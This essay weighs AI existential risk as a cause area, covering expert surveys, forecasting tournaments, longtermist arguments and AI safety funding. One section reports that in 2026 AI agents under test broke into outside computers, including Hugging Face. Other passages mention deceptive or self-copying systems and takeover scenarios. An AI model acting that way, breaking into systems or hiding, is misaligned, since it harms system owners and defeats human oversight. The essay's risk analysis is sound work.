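These medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the group asked only about loss of control had the highest median, as a similar group did in 2022. Mentioning a specific mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

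Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and would probably be less easily swayed, but their 5% is still a judgment rather than a measurement.

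It is also unclear how much their expertise helps. A researcher can know how to train a neural network without knowing how governments would respond to a rogue one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In the larger survey, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. This may be because they understood the arguments better, or because people who were already worried had spent more time thinking about the risks.

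Who is surveyed can change the answer tenfold. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same question as Grace's 1,321 researchers, gave a median answer in the 40–60% range before the event began. People who choose to spend an evening on AI and extinction are not typical, but some of the difference may be due to timing, since the audience answered more than two years after the researchers, following much progress in AI.

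Estimates for lesser disasters are higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 if nothing much changed. But "catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, and Carlsmith puts the losses from Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion. A 10% chance of such a loss would justify a lot of spending on prevention, but it isn't evidence that extinction is equally likely.

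### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

Survey respondents spend little time on each question and lose nothing by being wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a much more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on various global threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The 169 participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams, and could earn bonuses for persuading others.

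The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and few people changed their minds.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. They may not have been better at judging the risks, though, because someone can accurately predict a common opinion that is wrong.

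The experts were not a representative group. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

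In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because the public and policymakers had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of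 GPT-4.

Both the sceptics and the concerned participants thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics expected it to take much longer after that for AI to become the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this by 2450, and the median concerned participant by 2045. The sceptics also thought AI systems were less likely to develop lethal goals, doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everybody, and had more faith in society's response.

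The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought first of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. An argument like Carlsmith's is unlikely to settle the dispute, because the sceptics distrust arguments of that form.

The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy. 80,000 Hours lists the 30% figure among the tournament's results, but it comes from this later study and covers outcomes well short of extinction. Several sceptics thought even their own estimates for this century were worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

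The disagreement changes AI's total score by only a few points, because 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale. If Wiblin had used the sceptics' 0.12%, AI would have scored about 24 points instead of 27. With the concerned group's 20%, it would have reached the maximum for scale and a total of 28. The charity treats a difference of about three points as close to a tie, but the sceptics' figure still implies that the work is about 27 times less valuable than Wiblin thought.

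### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The tournament also included short-range questions, and participants have already got some wrong. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

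The data don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions that had known answers by then, including ones on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long run than inaccurate ones. Both groups were also less accurate than a simple formula that extended current trends.

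AI researchers may also have been too cautious in some of their forecasts. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematical journals. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts with a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites this post. If a leading journal accepts an AI-proved theorem from any of the manuscripts, the researchers' estimate will have been nearly two decades too long.

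Forecasts for human-level AI also depend on how the question is worded. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked others about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, though the two milestones sound almost identical. People asked to name the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task chose dates about 17 years away, while people asked to estimate the probability for given years implied dates about 34 years away.

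*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes this problem and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. It also reports wide disagreement among experts on a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute panel. A quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. But the median expert expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040.

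The 2022 tournament asked about AGI more directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and superforecasters gave 1%. AI could become dangerous well before reaching that milestone, for example by becoming superb at hacking while still drafting contracts worse than a good lawyer.

### The break-ins of 2026

The sceptics in the 2023 study said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory, and some such demonstrations now exist.

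In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems while their developers were testing them. The main case was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

These incidents make parts of the theory much harder to call science fiction. The agents went beyond the tests and broke into other people's computers, so the worry that a capable system might do harm nobody wanted no longer rests on invented cases like Wiblin's cancer drug. Computers are also among the resources that Carlsmith argues would help a system with almost any goal, though a break-in alone does not show what the goal was.

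These incidents are weaker evidence about the later stages of a catastrophe. Getting into a company's computers is much less than gaining lasting control over people, and the damage was far below a trillion dollars. People also noticed, and pauses in development followed. But a system that copied itself or hid would be much harder to catch.

How far someone should change their estimate depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a person put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and thought that incidents like these had a 90% chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance in any other. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, their estimate should rise only to about 7%. If they had instead given such incidents a 10% chance in a safe world, it should rise to 32%. A sceptic who started at 0.12% and assumed the same 90% and 10% chances should go to about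 1%. Carlsmith expected failures of growing severity even if people eventually dealt with them, so he should change his estimate less after the events of 2026 than someone who had thought that AI agents would simply do as they were told.

### The case against catastrophe

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called fears of extinction "preposterous". 80,000 Hours reports his view that people can engineer AI to be safe, and replies that he has underestimated the technology before. In 2022 he said that systems like ChatGPT would never be able to say what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, but they now answer such questions easily. That mistake is a reason to doubt his predictions about what AI can't do, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about safety. He still thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will not lead to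 human-level intelligence. If he is right, the systems that do may be very different from the ones researchers study today.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them. A new AI model may be available immediately, but hospitals, banks and courts still have to find uses for it, test it, and change how they work.

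They also distinguish between what a system can do and how much power it has. Even a very clever system needs access to money, machinery and other people's computers to do great harm, and organisations are slow to grant that access where mistakes could do serious damage. They argue that nobody would put the system in Bostrom's paperclip factory in charge of anything important, because a system that took its instructions so literally would already have failed at many smaller jobs. People could also limit its permissions, monitor it, and shut it down if something went wrong, as with other risky equipment.

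Someone who shares Wiblin's fears would answer that a deceptive system would perform well in all the smaller jobs. Slow adoption is also little protection against incidents like the break-ins, because the agents reached outside computers during testing, before any customer had decided to trust them. But the incidents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory in another way, since the failures came early and did harm that people could bear. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Carlsmith largely about whether people will keep learning such lessons in time.

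The philosopher David Thorstad argues against runaway self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Thorstad thinks the history of research is evidence against this. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but each doubling came to require many more researchers than it had in the 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks. If half the time in a research project is spent on experiments that nobody can speed up, even instant thinking would make the project only twice as fast.

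Other AI researchers are split on this question. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, the median answer was in the 41–60% range. Some AI programs can already rewrite parts of themselves and test the results, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that this alone does not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

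If Thorstad is right, people will have more time to notice and correct failures, which would lower Carlsmith's 40% probability that a disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. The probability would still be above zero, because Carlsmith did not assume a sudden leap in ability and thought competition could keep unsafe systems in use even if progress were gradual. Thorstad's argument also has little bearing on the risk of someone using AI to design a pathogen, which doesn't require runaway AI or rapid economic growth.

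## What is at stake, with and without future generations

The scale of the problem depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people would lose in one. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. The second loss could be anywhere from a few times to more than a million times as large as the first, depending on how long humanity would otherwise last, though some people don't consider it a loss at all. The danger to people alive today is enough to justify spending billions of dollars on reducing the risk, provided the money does some good. But the claim that reducing it matters more than almost anything else depends on counting future generations.

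### The argument from future people

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes a future that Bostrom considered conservative, in which humanity stays on Earth for another billion years with a stable population of one billion. If each life lasts a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would then save an expected 100 million lives. Anyone who accepts this calculation should prefer that reduction to saving 99 million people for certain.

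*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that, as Thornley explains in *Summary*, what matters most about anything people do now is how it affects the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the future population range from 10^14 people, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, to 10^36, if it fills the Milky Way. They also estimate that the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost 14 cents for each life it could be expected to save.

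The argument depends on four assumptions as well as the large number of possible future people. The first is that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, which many people accept. The second is that creating additional happy lives is good, which is much more controversial because nobody seems to be wronged if a child is never conceived. The third is that people today can reduce the risk in a way that has lasting benefits. The fourth is that they should maximise expected value even when the chance of success is minute.

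Southan (2022) describes a version of the argument that avoids the premise about creating lives. In it, Greaves and MacAskill take a large future population as given and ask how to make its members better off. This version could justify work to prevent a permanent AI-run tyranny. It is much less useful as an argument for preventing extinction, because extinction determines whether those people will exist.

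### Counting only people alive today

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. In a population of 8 billion, those probabilities imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths. These figures are rough, since many people alive now will die of other causes before 2100 and others will be born.

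Spread over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the expected deaths from AI come to about 400,000 a year on the superforecasters' estimate and 3 million on the experts'. Lead kills about a million people a year, so AI is a smaller problem than lead on the first estimate and about three times as large on the second. On either estimate, AI is a serious problem, but not an astronomically larger one than lead.

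Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, take the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution and apply it to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

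They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume the package would reduce the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. At least five in nine people would die in such a disaster, so among 330 million Americans the reduction would save about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

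Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive in 2025. The package passes the test even without counting benefits to foreigners or later generations.

The assumed reduction in risk is a judgment, and it affects the result more than any other input they vary. Their best guess is 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefit five times as large. Using the department's main value for a life, $11.8 million, raises the benefit by about 70%, and discounting by 3% instead of 7% raises it by almost half. The package's costs exceed its benefits if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

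AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the total is a poor guide to the value of AI work alone. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the ten-year risk by about one chance in 65,000. If AI risk is spread evenly up to 2100, this is about 3% of the decade's AI risk on the superforecasters' estimate and about 0.4% on the experts'. Someone fairly sceptical about AI could still think that $10 billion would achieve that reduction.

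Shulman and Thornley think governments should not act on the longtermist argument, because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and voters would not accept that. They also think governments would lose little by ignoring it, because the best work on AI and pandemics already passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Further spending would achieve less, partly because projects overlap. In one example, a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond a thousand people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

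Ignoring future generations does change how AI compares with other dangers. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. On his figures, AI is 100 times as great a danger as nuclear war to someone who cares mainly about the long run, but only about twice as great to someone counting the deaths of people now alive. The case for refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation weakens even more, since they would save hardly anyone living today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

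### How much of the economy to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers the risk from AI alone, starting with a comparison to COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

In his model, a typical person has an income y and spends x of it on reducing the risk. The person chooses x to maximise

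u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming the rest of the income, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the person's life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until another dollar's worth of safety is worth no more than a dollar's worth of consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this leads to

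s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of average consumption, or about $10 million, for the value of a life. Their product is 1.8%, so s is slightly less than 2% of income.

His full calculation assumes a 1% risk at the end of ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. The optimal amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the optimal amount averages 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them it is zero. Counting a future population as large as today's raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

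These percentages look far too high, because they don't fit Jones's own value of life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. That would cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model in this version of the paper, dated March 2025, appears to compare ten years of spending with the satisfaction from only one year of consumption. With all ten years counted, the same equation gives optimal spending of zero on his main assumptions, and a positive amount only if the ten-year risk is above about 2.4%.

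Even if that correction is right, it does not mean that small budgets are wasted. Jones assumes that each of the first few hundred billion dollars achieves about the same, and not very much. In his model, $10 billion reduces the risk by only about one chance in 800,000. Wiblin's scores from 2017 imply that an extra $100,000 a year reduced the risk of a serious catastrophe by one chance in 300,000, but he was describing a tiny field, whereas Jones was describing a mobilisation of the whole economy. The value of a life matters much less, since Jones's low and high figures, $5 million and $15 million, differ only by a factor of three, while the estimates of what the next dollar achieves differ by a factor thousands of times larger.

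Concern for people alive today can also favour taking risks with AI. In an earlier paper, Jones asked what risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth of 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. Everyone alive today will die without such advances, so they may find a gamble on much longer lives attractive. The gamble looks much worse to a longtermist, who also counts everyone it might prevent from existing.

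### If the danger never passes

Many longtermists think that existential risk is high and that reducing it is therefore enormously valuable. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second.

Suppose that every century of human life is equally valuable and that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. These chances add up to an expected future of only four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk but none of the later risks would raise the chances to 100%, 80%, 64% and so on, which add up to five centuries, a gain of one century.

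The result is the same for any constant risk r per century. The expected future is (1 − r)/r centuries, and eliminating this century's risk raises it to 1/r, which is always one century more. At a risk of 0.1% per century, for example, the expected future rises from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is no larger because humanity still faces the same risk in every later century.

Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 of today's centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2%. The future is therefore astronomically valuable mainly for people who think the risk per century is low.

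A second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's 10^16 lives. To have even one chance in 100 million of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to reduce existential risk to about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists expect this century. Bostrom's reduction sounds tiny only because he states it as a single number for the whole billion years.

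The world's population may also shrink. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries. Thorstad cites the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that if the global rate settles at 1.66, only 20–30 billion more people will ever be born. He acknowledges that such long projections are uncertain, and he leaves out digital minds, which would not depend on human birth rates. If such minds are possible and their welfare counts, advanced AI could make this estimate far too low.

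The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Each figure is the expected number of lives saved by reducing this century's extinction risk by one chance in a million. The two constant-risk rows assume 10 billion lives per century.

| Whose lives count, and how long humanity lasts | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people now alive | 8,000 |
| Future births if birth rates settle at 1.66 | 20,000–30,000 |
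| A constant risk of 20% per century | 50,000 |
| A constant risk of 1% per century | 1 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for Earth alone | 100 million |
| Bostrom's billion years on Earth | 10 billion |

Even with a constant 20% risk, the work is about six times as valuable when future generations are counted as when only people now alive are. Thorstad's argument is therefore an argument against the astronomical figures near the bottom of the table. It does not show that reducing the risk is worthless, and he accepts that some projects may be worth funding just for the sake of people now alive.

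### A dangerous period that ends

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have learned how to destroy themselves but not yet how to avoid doing so. If humanity gets through this period, it may be safe for a very long time, so helping it survive this century would also help secure that long future.

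Thorstad agrees that a fall in risk after a dangerous period could restore the astronomical values, but only if that period is short and the later risk is extremely low. His figures show the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
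|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The level of risk after the danger ends matters a great deal if the danger lasts two centuries, but has almost no effect on the result if it lasts 50, because humanity will almost certainly die out first. For the work to be worth 160 centuries, the risk per century has to fall from one in five to one in 10,000, a 2,000-fold drop.

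Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser and more united. But the largest countries each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would protect only about six times as many people as one of them does. It would protect twenty times as many as a country with 5% of the world's people, but Thorstad doubts that even an increase of that size could make the world thousands of times safer. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence could presumably reach Mars too.

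The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. He mainly objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties the risk to how much people consume, whereas engineered pathogens and rogue AI come from new technology. Safety research may also create new risks, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

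He sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is the most important omission for anyone deciding whether to work on AI. An AI that obeyed its makers and helped them detect pathogens or enforce treaties might reduce later risks far faster than wisdom or space travel would, but it might also become the permanent tyranny that longtermists fear.

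Longtermists do not have to be sure that the danger will end. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that a risk of 20% per century lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries, nearly all of it from the case in which the risk falls. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. This argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats a constant 20% risk as certain, but it makes the value of the work depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

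### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Some people accept Bostrom's arithmetic but would still rather save 99 million people for certain than reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. They think a theory has gone wrong if it implies that a large enough prize can justify any gamble, however small the chance of winning. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A related objection is that each future person gains only a tiny chance of a better life, and that no number of such weak claims should outweigh the claim of someone dying now.

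The most common reply is that the chances involved in AI are not tiny. If the risk is several percent and a large programme could remove a tenth of it, the programme is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than many ordinary safety measures are to prevent an accident. One researcher's share of that chance is far smaller, about one in 300,000 on Wiblin's figures, but people routinely vote and wear seat belts at comparable odds, and defending those choices doesn't require a theory about infinitesimal probabilities.

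This reply preserves the case for working on AI at all, but not all of Bostrom's conclusion. A person who disregards every chance below one in a million could still support a research programme with a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting extinction. But they would have to drop claims that rest on small chances of settling the galaxy, and those claims account for most of AI's astronomical advantage over other causes.

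### Not knowing what will help

Nobody can trace the effects of an action over thousands of years. Even a drive to the shops delays other drivers and may change which children they later conceive, and one of those children might become a tyrant or cure a disease. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this problem as "cluelessness". In its simplest form the problem is harmless, because an unforeseeable tyrant is just as likely if someone stays at home as if they drive, so the two possibilities cancel out.

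The problem is harder when people have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Slowing down AI could give researchers more time to make it safe. But Jones cites work by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be better, because it could get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner. If they are right, a slowdown could increase the total risk. We can't assume the two effects cancel out, because they have different causes and nobody knows which is larger.

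Longtermists reply that extinction is the clearest exception to cluelessness. Most effects of an action fade or get lost among other causes, but extinction is permanent, so preventing it foreseeably changes the distant future. When nobody knows which projects would help, people can also fund more research or save money until they learn more. This is a reason to study AI risk before choosing a policy, but it is little help to someone who must decide now whether to slow down AI, because waiting for better evidence also has unknown effects.

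Cluelessness also affects people who care only about the present, though less severely. They too need to know whether a policy would make AI safer over the next few decades, but not whether the survivors' descendants would live well in a million years.

### Better futures as well as longer ones

Bostrom's argument leads to a rule he calls "maxipok". According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, the rule is that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In an earlier essay, Bostrom wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a certain kind of utilitarian.

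In 2025, MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought argued that improving the future may matter as much as ensuring that humanity survives. Humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what it might have, for example by mistreating digital minds or leaving a few people in charge of everything. The expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be if humanity survived.

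Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that survivors would achieve half of what is possible. The expected value of the future is then 40% of the best case. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise that to 50%. If the risk stayed the same, raising what survivors achieve from 50% to 62.5% of what is possible would also bring the expected value to 50%. If survivors would otherwise achieve only a tenth of what is possible, there is even more to gain from improving the future and less from preventing extinction.

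This makes some dangers from AI more important than a count of expected deaths suggests. A small group that used AI to seize power might kill relatively few people but control the future for a very long time. Yet people agree far more widely that extinction is bad than about what an excellent future would look like. A bad decision today is also easier to defend against if later generations can reverse it. Anyone who accepts the Forethought view therefore has a particular reason to worry about AI decisions that would be hard to undo, such as who controls the first very powerful systems.

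## How neglected the problem still is

Wiblin's case in 2017 depended heavily on how neglected the problem was. Doubling the whole field would have cost only about $10 million a year. Funders have since raised their spending fifty- to a hundredfold. AI safety still gets far less money than global health, and some parts of the field are almost empty, but an extra dollar now makes less difference than it did in 2017.

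### The money

Wiblin put worldwide spending at $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017. Seb Farquhar reached similar totals in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), with $1.75 million for 2014, $3.3 million for 2015, $6.6 million for 2016 and a rough forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014, MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford did almost all the work. At the end of 2016, the largest research group, MIRI, still had only seven research fellows.

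Farquhar counted only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He left out computer scientists who studied related questions for other reasons, and people working on near-term policy. He included safety researchers at companies, estimating their cost at about $300,000 each. He warned that a researcher who moved from a nonprofit to OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without achieving ten times as much, so some of the growth in spending came from higher pay.

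The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, is the fullest tally for recent years. The totals below are the sums of its columns.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
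| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Some of this money is counted twice, because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. The overlap is probably small. Even if every dollar from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund also appeared in another row, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by less than 4%.

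The plans are less certain. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the grants, worth more than $130 million, that it was finalising in June. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million and Longview only repeats its 2025 total, the sum for 2026 is about $1.6 billion.

Most of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion seems to be for AI, though Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in September 2026 that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. She counted biosecurity separately, but some fieldbuilding grants also help people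 who work on other catastrophic risks.

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, but its largest grants last several years, so not all of that money will be spent in one year. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. A reasonable estimate of the field's current annual spending is therefore $500 million to $1 billion.

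Manifund's table covers donors and omits most company and government spending. A count of staff in 2025 found about 90 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. According to the blog The Counterfactual, most senior researchers at such companies earn between $500,000 and $1 million, so 90 of them would add $45–90 million in pay, before computing costs. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of over £27 million, to which several AI companies contribute. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. Even if all this came to $200 million a year, it would lower the 2025 neglectedness score by only about a quarter of a point.

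### The people

The 2025 count was about 1,100 full-time workers, compared with 400 in 2022 and Wiblin's estimate of fewer than 100 in 2017. The researcher who made it listed every relevant organisation he could find and estimated how many people at each worked on the problem. Such estimates are rough. His list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. He also counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks from very advanced AI.

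The larger errors probably make the count too low. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be an underestimate because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks. University researchers who study the same questions under another name are easy to miss.

The count also has gaps inside AI companies. It includes policy staff only at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nobody at xAI. Deciding whom to include is also hard. An engineer who trains a model to refuse help with weapons, or who protects it from theft, reduces the danger but also makes the product easier to sell. A broad definition could add a great many people, but most of them would be doing work that the companies need anyway. The rubric excludes indirect effort, but that rule is very hard to apply to a company whose staff want both to reduce the danger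 and to sell the product.

### Scoring neglect again

Wiblin's figure of $10 million a year scored 8 points for neglectedness. On the same rubric, $500 million scores 4.6 and $1 billion scores 4. Counting staff instead of money gives a higher score, 5.9 for 1,100 people or about 5 for 3,000, but the rule is to use the lower score.

| Assumptions | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
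| Wiblin in 2017 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| $500 million a year, nothing else changed | 15 | 4.6 | 4 | 23.6 |
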